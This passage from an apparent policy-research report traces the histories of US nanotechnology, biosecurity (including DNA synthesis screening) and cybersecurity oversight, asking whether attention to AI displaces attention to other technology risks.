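
A field experiment could reach more offices and measure what they do instead of what they say. An organization might invite half of all state legislators to a briefing on AI and the other half to one on an unrelated subject. A week later, a different organization would invite all of them to a briefing on biosecurity. Fewer acceptances from the AI group than from the other group would be a sign of displacement, and more would be a sign of linkage.

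Survey and field experiments both measure individual choices, but a few leaders decide how a legislature spends most of its time, often after bargaining. Naseer and colleagues suggest extending their budget task to officials who negotiate with one another, which would be closer to how a committee or cabinet sets priorities.

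## The history of nanotechnology oversight

Case histories trace how a government handled a risk over decades, which no survey or game can do. They put events in order, so they can rule out a supposed cause that came too late. They can also show how an issue lost attention, for example by identifying which chamber failed to pass a bill. They are poor evidence of how common displacement or linkage is, because few technology risks have a long history and researchers choose their cases already knowing the outcome. Researchers who study fading attention choose nanotechnology because attention to it faded. They also cannot rerun the history without the competing issues. The same limits apply to the histories of biosecurity and cybersecurity.

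### Early promises and early fears

President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, in his budget for the following year. Six agencies took part at first, and 20 departments, agencies and commissions did by 2026. The initiative has no research budget of its own, so each agency decides how much of its money to spend on nanotechnology. A small National Nanotechnology Coordination Office helps the agencies plan together and collects their spending figures every year. The initiative's main aim was to speed up the development of a technology that officials called the next industrial revolution, and safety was one goal among several.

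In 2000, Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology could cause human extinction. Machines too small to see might copy themselves, escape control, and turn everything on Earth into more copies, a scenario known as "gray goo". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* soon brought a similar idea to a much larger audience. Environmental groups such as the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth worried about more ordinary risks and disputed assurances that nanomaterials were safe. Many scientists in the field mostly feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

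Congress put the National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in December 2003 with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The Act authorized research funding for five agencies through fiscal 2008. It also required annual spending reports, regular outside reviews, and research on public attitudes and social effects. But the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* points out that the Act set up no new funding agency, and the money had to come from existing budgets. The Act was a research law and gave regulators no new powers over products.

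The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the risks of nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report found no sign that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It concentrated on loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. It recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals, and that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous until more was known.

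This turned a problem that no agency could handle into one that chemical and workplace regulators already understood. The fear of gray goo does not seem to have distracted officials from the less dramatic risks of particles, since spending on particle safety rose steeply in the following years. That is consistent with the experiments in which headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms, though a single case cannot show how much officials would have spent if nobody had mentioned gray goo.

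### Counting the money for safety

The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress. Its report *Nanotechnology* (2012) found that agencies had reported $38 million of research on environmental, health and safety risks in fiscal 2006 and $90 million in 2010. Inflation explains little of the increase. By 2010, this research made up about 5% of all federal spending on nanotechnology.

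The auditors then reviewed the 236 safety projects that seven agencies had listed for 2010. For 43 of them, or 18%, it was not clear that safety was the main purpose. The 43 projects cost $15.5 million, and some were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution, detect pathogens or improve medical imaging. The National Science Foundation funded 20 of them, and its officials said they had counted any project with some relevance to safety.

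If agencies overcounted their spending on nanotechnology safety research by a similar proportion in 2006, that spending still grew. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also found that agencies used different rules for splitting a project between categories, which made any trend hard to measure. Although GAO had recommended clearer guidance in 2008, the White House science office had issued none by February 2012. GAO then asked the office to set targets for safety research and estimate the cost of the necessary work. It closed both recommendations in 2016 because nobody had carried them out. Without a cost estimate, officials could not tell whether $90 million was enough.

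The table combines later figures from *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) and the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (National Science and Technology Council, 2026). The amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. From 2024 on, the safety column shows a newer category called "responsible development", so comparisons with earlier years are rough.

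| Fiscal year | All nanotechnology | Safety or responsible development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,351 | 38 | 2.8% |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 90 | 4.7% |
| 2013 | 1,550 | 115 | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 | 99 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 2,248 | 54 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | 49 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 | 15.5 | 1.1% |

Funding for safety research peaked in 2013, a decade after the Act. Its share of the nanotechnology budget rose that year partly because the total had fallen. By 2024, the total had reached a new high in cash terms, while safety funding had roughly halved. The Biden administration requested $2.2 billion for 2025, which was well below the 2010 budget after inflation, though the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* called it an all-time record.

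The decline varied widely between agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency reported about $18 million of safety research in 2010 and $4 million under the newer category in 2024. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, whose sole job is research to protect workers, counts all its nanotechnology research as safety research and reported about $10 million in both years. This fits the prediction that specialists with a permanent responsibility for a risk keep working on it after leaders lose interest.

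However, such specialists have little protection from cuts imposed from above. The Trump administration's request for 2026 included no nanotechnology money for the institute. It would have cut funding for the whole initiative by about a third and for responsible development by about two-thirds. The National Science Foundation's nanotechnology money would also have fallen by two-thirds, while the military's would have grown. These changes look like part of general cuts to civilian science, and nothing in the figures suggests that the savings were meant for work on another technology risk. The 2026 figures show what the administration requested, which Congress can ignore, rather than what agencies spent.

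### The renewal that never passed

The Act's funding authorizations ended with fiscal 2008. An authorization permits a program and suggests how much it should get, but the money comes from appropriations bills, and Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire. Many other parts of the Act had no end date. The initiative therefore continued without a renewal, so senators faced no deadline to pass one.

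The House passed a renewal on June 5, 2008, by 407 votes to 6. Better safety research was a main purpose of the bill, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen Nanotechnology Safety Research* (2008). The bill would have put a White House official in charge of an annual plan for safety research and required a public database of the projects. The House suspended its rules to pass the bill, according to *House Bills*, a legislative record kept by the National Institutes of Health, so the bill needed very little floor time there.

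The Senate did not act on the House's nanotechnology bill before the session ended. In February 2009, the House passed an identical bill by voice vote, and Ralph Hall, the science committee's senior Republican, told members they were trying again (AIP's *House Passes Nano Bill* (2009) reprints his remarks). The Senate did not pass that bill either. In 2010, the House put nearly the same text into a larger bill renewing federal science programs, but the Senate removed the nanotechnology text before the larger bill became law.

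Interest in Congress then weakened. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody introduced a comprehensive renewal of the Act in 2011 or 2012. Bills in both chambers in 2014 and in the House in 2015 included one, but none passed. A 2017 science law amended the Act only to require the outside reviews every four years instead of every three.

The 2025 review recommended that Congress renew the program as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus it on laboratories and equipment. As of April 2026, Congress had not adopted the recommendation. Even if it did, the new law would probably help researchers who need microscopes more than those who study whether nanoparticles harm the lungs.

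A lapsed authorization is by itself weak evidence of lost attention. The law behind the federal quantum program expired in 2023, and attempts to renew it had also failed by January 2026, when two senators introduced a new bill (Nextgov's *Sens. Young, Cantwell introduce National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization* (2026)). But quantum technology still had active sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved its own renewal bill that April. Nanotechnology seems to have had no comparable push in 2025 or 2026.

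Smaller provisions on nanotechnology safety did better as part of larger bills. In 2010, a Senate bill proposed $25 million a year to study nanomaterials in products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. It failed, as did a similar bill in 2011. In July 2012, Congress told the health department to expand this research, in a must-pass bill that renewed the fees drug companies pay for reviews of their products. The provision became law because it was tied to a deadline more than because it was tied to a related risk.

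### Why attention faded

Competition from other issues is one possible explanation. In 2026, the committee that had written the 2008 renewal was busy with newer technologies. It approved the quantum bill and AI bills, including one on AI education that passed 33 to 0, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. On its own, that year's activity could suggest that AI and quantum technology had taken nanotechnology's place.

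AI and quantum technology probably did not displace the nanotechnology renewals, because they had little place on the agenda of Congress when the renewals stalled between 2008 and 2015. If something displaced the first renewal in the Senate, the financial crisis and the presidential election of 2008 are more likely causes, though no public account seems to give the Senate's reason. The failure also did not reduce funding at first, since spending on safety research grew for another five years.

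If other spending displaced safety money in later years, it was more likely spending on other nanotechnology work than on a rival risk. The total nanotechnology budget rose by about half between 2015 and 2024 while safety money shrank. The share for applications and devices grew from under 24% in 2016 to over 38% in 2024. The agencies chose to spend the additional money on developing the technology. A study of competition among technology risks would miss this because it would compare nanotechnology with AI and pathogens, rather than comparing safety and development work within nanotechnology.

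Another explanation is that the feared harms did not appear. Nobody built gray goo, and no accident caused widespread public worry about nanoparticles. In March 2010, AOL News ran an investigative series arguing that nanoparticles could cause disease and that the government was doing little about it. The coordination office replied that the risks found so far were essentially theoretical and had to be weighed against jobs and better products. *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016), a review of nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology, reports that the series got little public notice.

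The lack of a focusing event helps explain why public interest declined and no policy window opened, but it does not show that the materials were safe. GAO noted that some studies had found signs of toxicity in certain carbon nanotubes and in very small particles of titanium dioxide, which is used in sunscreen. There was also little information on how many workers were exposed. Christopher Bosso, a political scientist who has written a history of pesticide policy, compares nanomaterials with DDT, a pesticide whose harms took decades to establish even though its benefits were obvious at once.

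Bosso's explanation is that existing regulators took on nanotechnology product by product. Early writers treated it as a unique, revolutionary force, but once companies began selling products, regulation depended on what each product was for. Clothing treated with tiny silver particles to kill bacteria falls under pesticide law, and a nanoparticle that carries medicine to the brain is regulated as a drug. Each product therefore went to an agency and interest groups that already existed, and "nanotechnology" stopped being a useful category for regulation.

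If Bosso is right, some of the attention to nanotechnology continued under other names. A drug reviewer who spends a month on a nanoparticle medicine is still overseeing nanotechnology, although a search for hearings or bills on the subject would find nothing. The Food and Drug Administration's nanotechnology spending rose from just under $8 million a year in earlier reports to between $11 million and $12 million in the mid-2020s, because companies were submitting more nanotechnology products for review. The National Academies describe nanotechnology as "no longer an emerging scientific area" and report that its methods are used in fields from microchips to farming.

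Absorption fits the whole sequence better than the other explanations. It explains why the decline began before AI competed for attention and why work continued in agencies with permanent duties. It also depends on the absence of a disaster, since a serious accident might have kept nanotechnology a separate issue. However, Bosso's main evidence is a set of academic papers, which are a better guide to how scholars' thinking changed than to how officials spent their time.

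In the United States, nanomaterials came under existing chemicals regulation, which had gaps. The main chemicals law, passed in 1976, had let about 62,000 existing substances stay on the market without systematic testing and allowed companies to keep much of their data secret. In 2008 and 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to volunteer information about their nanomaterials but learned little. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2011 that the agency had legal authority over nanomaterials but lacked the information and procedures to manage their risks.

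Bosso argues that such old laws survive because the organized groups around them cannot agree on a replacement, and that fundamental reform is unlikely without a crisis. Congress did revise the chemicals law in 2016, with support from both industry and some environmental groups. The revised law requires safety reviews of chemicals already on the market and limits companies' claims to secrecy. Bosso considers the change modest and attributes it partly to the arrival of nanomaterials. If he is right, concern about nanotechnology contributed to a law on all chemicals, though it had not led to a law specific to nanotechnology.

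Few groups kept pushing for nanotechnology oversight once it was absorbed into the regulation of existing products. Bosso predicted that no lasting coalition would form around the technology's risks, because groups concerned with pesticides or drugs would follow those products instead. By 2016, most federal funding for research on nanotechnology's ethical and social effects had ended, leaving a loose network of researchers trained with that money. The coordination office also survived, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts, but it could not make agencies fund safety work.

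In February 2026, the National Science Foundation announced up to $100 million over five years for as many as 16 research sites serving both quantum and nanoscale technology, the National Law Review reported. The Quantum Computing Report describes the program as the direct successor to a network of laboratories that had been for nanotechnology alone. The link to quantum technology, a more fashionable field, has kept the laboratories open. It helps safety research much less, because the risks of quantum computing and inhaled particles are unrelated even when the two fields share a clean room.

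### A more favorable reading, and AI

In a 2023 article in The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study the future of innovation, described nanotechnology oversight as largely a success. They argued that nanotechnology did well because its leaders took the risks seriously early and listened to a wide range of people outside the field, including educators, activists and social scientists. Industry, government and advocacy groups formed partnerships, and international bodies worked on common standards. Maynard and Dudley thought AI policy was far more closed, since the White House consulted company executives and the Senate preferred technical witnesses.

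Maynard co-chaired the government's working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, so he knows the subject well but is also judging work he helped lead. A larger problem with the argument is that nanotechnology might have thrived without the broad consultation that preceded its commercial success, because its products were useful and no disaster occurred. A thriving industry is also a poor measure of oversight. According to GAO, the same government could not say what its safety research should achieve or what it would cost.

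Bosso, like Maynard and Dudley, credits early federal funding of research on nanotechnology's social effects with creating a group of experts who did not depend on industry. The two accounts differ mainly over what came next. Maynard and Dudley describe foundations that allowed the field to flourish, while Bosso describes temporary funding and regulators who still worked mostly within the laws of the 1970s.

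The lesson for AI is probably to give safety work a permanent institution and budget while interest is high. The fast growth in nanotechnology safety research came within about ten years of the Act, and the work that lasted best was at an institute with a standing duty to protect workers. Existing regulators can handle some AI risks better than others. The agency that reviews medical devices can review AI systems that read medical scans, much as drug regulators review nanoparticle drugs. But no agency has decades of experience with systems that escape their operators' control, so if attention to that risk fades, there may be no older program to take over the work.

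## The history of biosecurity policy

Biosecurity, unlike nanotechnology, has had a series of focusing events. Since 2001, the United States has dealt with the anthrax letters, a dispute over laboratory-made bird flu, Ebola and COVID-19. People in the field often describe the response as a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily after an attack or outbreak and then lose interest until the next one. If they are right, biosecurity would lose attention even if no other risk competed for it, much as in Downs's issue-attention cycle.

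### Four alarms and what they left

Anthrax spores mailed to news organizations and two senators killed five people in the autumn of 2001. President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill the following January. It put $1.1 billion into preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. State and local laboratories hired staff and bought equipment, but their spending surge was brief.

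The federal effort was still growing five years after the anthrax letters of 2001, and its lasting institutions date from those later years. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* lists the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which supported drugs and vaccines against attacks, and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which led to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA pays companies to develop such products. It also took on ordinary infections, awarding $959 million for work on antibiotics between 2010 and 2019.

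The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 led to much less policy change. Research teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A U.S. federal advisory board asked journals to withhold the details, then reversed itself in March 2012. That month the government told its agencies to review risky experiments on 15 pathogens and toxins, but Congress passed no major law and provided no large sum. In 2017, officials replaced a three-year pause on funding some of this research with a review process.

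Because these rules were executive policy, later administrations could rewrite them. The Biden administration did so in 2024, and the Trump administration replaced that version in July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. Under the new policy, research is judged by its possible consequences instead of by a short list of pathogens, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The policy also sets up an interagency group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

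Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money in December 2014, and the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC). By 2019, most of the emergency money had run out and the directorate was no longer a separate unit, but a network of American hospitals equipped to treat Ebola patients remained.

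Congress spent trillions of dollars in response to COVID-19, mostly on economic relief. In 2022, the Biden administration asked for another $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. That December, Congress created a White House pandemic office through a law attached to a must-pass spending bill. By mid-2025, the office had no staff.

### Panic and neglect in the budgets

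Biosecurity funding has been more sustained than the phrase "panic and neglect" implies. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* puts government investment in civilian biodefense research at about $79 billion from 2001 to roughly 2014, an average of about $6 billion a year and twice the size of the bill Bush signed in January 2002. Spending peaked early, since Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield all at once, but it did not collapse when the anthrax letters left the news. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, credit sustained support from Presidents Bush and Obama and from both parties in Congress.

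Recent figures don't show a quick collapse in biosecurity spending either. According to an analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer, spending across several departments peaked in 2024, four years after COVID-19 arrived, and fell slightly in 2025.

The White House then proposed much deeper cuts. Its fiscal 2026 request would have cut biodefense funding by 11%, or $3.4 billion out of $30.3 billion, according to *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026), a report from a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. (The $30.3 billion covers far more programs than the $79 billion series did, so comparing them doesn't show that spending grew fivefold.) Friedrichs adds that the 11% excludes cuts to the wider public health and research system on which biodefense depends.

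Congress rejected the largest of the proposed cuts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had $9.17 billion in 2024. The White House requested $4.32 billion for 2026, and Congress enacted $9.15 billion, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. Congress gave the National Institutes of Health $47.2 billion after the White House requested $27.9 billion. Flat funding is still a cut after inflation, and agencies may not spend the money on time. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) accuses the administration of delaying billions of dollars in public health grants.

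The administration has requested $3.3 billion for ASPR for 2027, $355 million less than the year before, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. Much of the saving would come from ending a $240 million program that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) says that related work would move to a CDC program.

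The cycle describes emergency funds and White House posts fairly well, but not the base budgets of permanent agencies, because those agencies receive annual appropriations and have members of Congress who defend them. Downs expected something close to this for institutions that governments create during an alarm.

Defenders of the phrase could reply that "neglect" means spending less than the danger warrants, even if spending is stable. Friedrichs points out that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats and that Congress has fully funded none of them. In July 2026, the health department published its own estimate of need, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which it said was not a budget request. Agencies nearly always want more money than they get, so a gap between plans and funding would be better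 evidence of neglect if it were wider for biosecurity than for other risks. Nobody seems to have compared them.

### The White House offices

White House biosecurity staff coordinate the agencies that share responsibility for biosecurity, and presidents can reorganize that staff without asking Congress. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the National Security Council merged the directorate created after Ebola into one that also dealt with weapons proliferation, and the old directorate's head left. Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook* describes this as terminating the office. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, argued in 2020 that the expertise had remained. Biden restored a separate directorate in 2021.

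Congress then tried to make part of the arrangement permanent. The 2022 law required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who was lead author of *American Biodefense*. The office coordinated the responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapped government spending on drugs, vaccines and tests. The NSC directorate continued beside it, so the White House had two biosecurity teams.

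Published counts of these staff differ. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that the office had more than 20 experts, while NOTUS reported a peak of 15.

| When | Number | Whom it probably covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Biden's term | up to 30 | Everyone at the White House working on biosecurity, in both teams | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Biden years | more than 20 | The pandemic office, probably with staff on loan | Think Global Health |
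| 2024 | 15 | The pandemic office's own employees | NOTUS |
| After the handover | 6 | Pandemic office staff who stayed | Think Global Health |
| End of June 2025 | 0 | The pandemic office | Think Global Health |
| July 2026 | 1, plus 1 at the NSC | The pandemic office's head and an NSC specialist | NOTUS |

Most of the figures are consistent, and the differences between them don't change the size of the fall. The figure of 30 is higher because it includes the NSC team. The figures of 15 and "more than 20" both describe the same office at about its largest. The most likely explanation for the gap is that only some people counted colleagues on loan from other agencies.

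Accounts also differ on the role of Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who joined the White House in early 2025. NOTUS describes him as the head of the pandemic office. According to Think Global Health, several outlets made this mistake, and Parker led the NSC directorate while the pandemic office had no director. The second account is probably right, since it comes from someone who had helped run the office. After Parker resigned in July 2025, both teams were empty.

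For the next year the White House relied on temporary help. Former officials told The Washington Post that the stand-ins included a junior fellow with no security clearance, a part-time worker from the research organization RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the field, and an Air Force doctor. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, in charge of the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC. Brenner still held that job on November 10, but the position of global health security coordinator was vacant, according to KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*.

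The administration had a reasonable argument for reorganizing. The Atlantic Council commentary notes that a separate pandemic office had split pandemic planning from other biodefense work, and that moving it into the NSC brought them together. But the administration was shrinking the NSC at the same time, and although a merger can reduce duplicated meetings, it does little good if the merged team has no staff.

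The 2022 law did not keep the office staffed. Congress can require a president to have an office, but it cannot easily make the president fill it, and the law's supporters had no deadline or expiring program they could use as leverage. BARDA was much harder to empty because it had contracts to manage and companies that depended on them.

### Competition or political choice

There seems to be no public account of the White House reassigning biosecurity specialists to AI or moving a biosecurity budget line to it, as one would expect if AI had displaced biosecurity there. The timing also doesn't fit that explanation. The pandemic office emptied between January and June 2025, when the administration's main aim for AI was to remove barriers to its development. Officials became alarmed about AI only in the spring of 2026, and biosecurity then began to regain attention.

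Political choice explains more than a lack of attention does. Many of Biden's staff would have left in any transition, but the new administration decided not to replace them. When NOTUS asked about pandemic preparedness, a White House spokesperson spoke of correcting a "damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". The health department also ended its funding for research on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had produced fastest against COVID-19, while other medical research continued. A lack of attention to biosecurity would not explain why the government singled out that technology.

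An opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) asks why an administration that suspects COVID-19 was engineered would cut defenses against engineered diseases. This may be partly because the administration's interest shifted within biosecurity. Its suspicion led mainly to new limits on research that might create a pandemic, rather than to preparations for one. A count of speeches on "biosecurity" could therefore show no decline in attention.

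The loss of staff probably slowed the administration's own policies. In May 2025, Trump ordered new rules on risky pathogen research and on DNA orders, with deadlines of three to six months, which officials missed. One former official told NOTUS that the people responsible "keep turning over". Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts of the research policy as a government contractor until August 2025, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. Nickels wanted strict limits on such research and may have underestimated how hard it was to get the agencies to agree. Neither he nor the former official blamed AI for the delays.

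Biosecurity agencies compete with one another for money, and would do so even if AI did not exist. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply chains, argued in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that spreading responsibility over many agencies gives them competing interests and keeps the government from setting priorities.

### DNA synthesis screening

Biologists can order DNA by typing a sequence into a supplier's website, and the supplier builds the molecule and mails it. In DNA synthesis screening, software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, a person looks into close matches, and the supplier checks that the customer has a legitimate use. Screening matters because a virus design, whether from a person or an AI model, can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical genetic material.

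The idea of screening DNA orders is much older than the alarm about AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with a 2002 experiment in which scientists made live poliovirus from mail-order DNA. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian had a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long, delivered to a house in London. Later that year, a US federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that followed them.

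The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Officials began reviewing it in 2018, after researchers built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The review stalled within the year, long before AI could have drawn officials' attention away from it, and restarted in August 2020 during the pandemic. The health department published much stricter guidance in October 2023, but this was also voluntary.

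President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same month, directed agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The advisory board had proposed almost the same requirement 17 years earlier. Specialists had kept the proposal alive, and an order about another technology gave them a chance to get it adopted, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

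Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also use Kingdon's theory, and count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Their count exaggerates the change somewhat, since it treats a letter from members of Congress and an executive order as one action each and omits the health department's 2020 request for comments. Six of the 18 came before Biden's order, so AI doesn't explain the whole revival. The pandemic had probably started it, and AI's particular contribution was to give screening legal force.

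The link also made screening vulnerable. When Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Homeland Security had not finished the technical standards and tests it had assigned them. In May, nine days after the funding requirement was due to start, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days as part of his order on biological research, which left suppliers and laboratories with a rule that was due to be rewritten.

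Concern about AI helped keep DNA synthesis screening on the agenda during the delay. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported screening (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, alongside DNA manufacturers and security experts (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). AI executives give up little by supporting the rule, because it doesn't regulate their products. The manufacturers' support is more significant, though established suppliers that already screen would gain if the law made their cheaper rivals do the same.

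The White House issued its replacement for the 2024 framework on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The table compares the replacement with that framework and with the first federal guidance, using details from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and Epstein and colleagues' *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

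| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Federally funded buyers | Federally funded buyers |
| Shortest dangerous sequence that screening should catch | 200 letters | 200 letters, with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | None required | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with screening tools that NIST has verified |
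| DNA printers in laboratories | Not covered | Makers check their customers | New machines must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not approved |

The 2026 policy takes full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks it can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy is stronger than the one Trump's order set aside, so the White House official who called Biden's version inadequate was partly right. But the delay left the government without a settled rule for well over a year.

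Several scientists described gaps in the new policy to the journal *Science*, and 王 (2026) reported their criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order fragments shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that older DNA printers remain in use and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought verified screening was real progress but doubted that NIST had the money for so much work in so little time. The rule reached the agenda because of AI, but NIST did not receive the staff to run it.

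The policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Many suppliers will probably screen all customers rather than run two systems, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. The European Union may close this gap first. A law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would cover every seller in the EU and fine violators up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

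### Commissions, proposals and laws

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology through a defense bill in 2021. Its final report, in April 2025, was mainly about keeping ahead of China and partly about safety. The commission recommended screening DNA orders and putting a single body in the Commerce Department in charge of safe biotechnology, instead of leaving oversight scattered across agencies.

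The commission had its clearest success in another defense bill. In December 2025, Congress restricted federal contracts with biotechnology companies that it considers security threats, chiefly Chinese ones, as the commission had urged. The provision protects supply chains and genetic data but does little to stop an outbreak. Jennings and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which advocates get further by presenting a technology as a matter of national defense. The Commerce Department has no such single body, although the November policy gave some of the work to NIST, which is part of the department.

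Friedrichs and the working group proposed a White House office with authority over biodefense budgets, a restored intelligence unit for biological threats, and mandatory screening for all DNA buyers. They also asked Congress to renew the 2006 preparedness law, parts of which had expired in 2023. The Atlantic Council proposed putting the national security adviser in charge and adding NSC staff. Friedrichs once ran the office that the new one would replace, and former officials tend to favor offices like their own. But both groups agree that someone near the president needs authority and staff. By November 2026, the White House had moved only slightly in that direction.

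More recent plans give more attention to AI. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), opens its chapter on prevention with about 19 pages on general-purpose AI models, compared with about six on DNA screening and laboratory regulation combined. If officials read only that chapter, the link with AI could well skew their priorities. The report as a whole is more balanced, with long chapters on detecting and responding to outbreaks, whatever their cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that deeper change is needed because the present system cannot detect or respond to some kinds of threat at all.

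Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers. The Senate bill, introduced by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January 2026, would also order a review of the government's scattered biosecurity powers. The House bill followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants sponsors to merge the two bills and is already aiming for the next Congress.

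## The history of cybersecurity policy

Unlike nanotechnology, cybersecurity gained lasting institutions. Between 2015 and 2021, the US Congress passed a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, created the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and gave the White House a national cyber director. CISA then lost almost a third of its staff in 2025, a year before AI-enabled attacks on government networks surged.

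### Why attention lasted

Serious cyberattacks are frequent, so the alarm over one has rarely faded before the next. In December 2020, investigators found that Russian-backed hackers had tampered with network software made by SolarWinds. The hack hit an estimated 18,000 government and business systems, according to The Washington Times (2021). The following May, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline and the meat producer JBS with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. A new attack every few months can restart Downs's issue-attention cycle.

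The victims of cyberattacks are easy to identify. A worker who inhales nanoparticles may never learn that they did any harm, but a pipeline company knows within hours that it has been attacked, and its chief executive can testify to Congress. Sometimes the victims are officials themselves. In 2015, the U.S. government disclosed that hackers had stolen its personnel office's records on about 21.5 million people, many of them federal employees.

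Foreign governments carry out many cyberattacks, which helps justify spending defense money on cybersecurity. The Pentagon requested about $13.5 billion for its cyber activities in fiscal 2024. That was nearly five times the $2.8 billion CISA received that year, according to Ma and Montgomery's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024). But military spending does little to protect hospitals or water utilities. Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University argued in Handler's *The 5×5* (2020) that spending on secure software and networks lagged behind investment in offensive capabilities. The annual defense bill helped civilian cybersecurity more than the defense budget did.

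### From failed bills to a new agency

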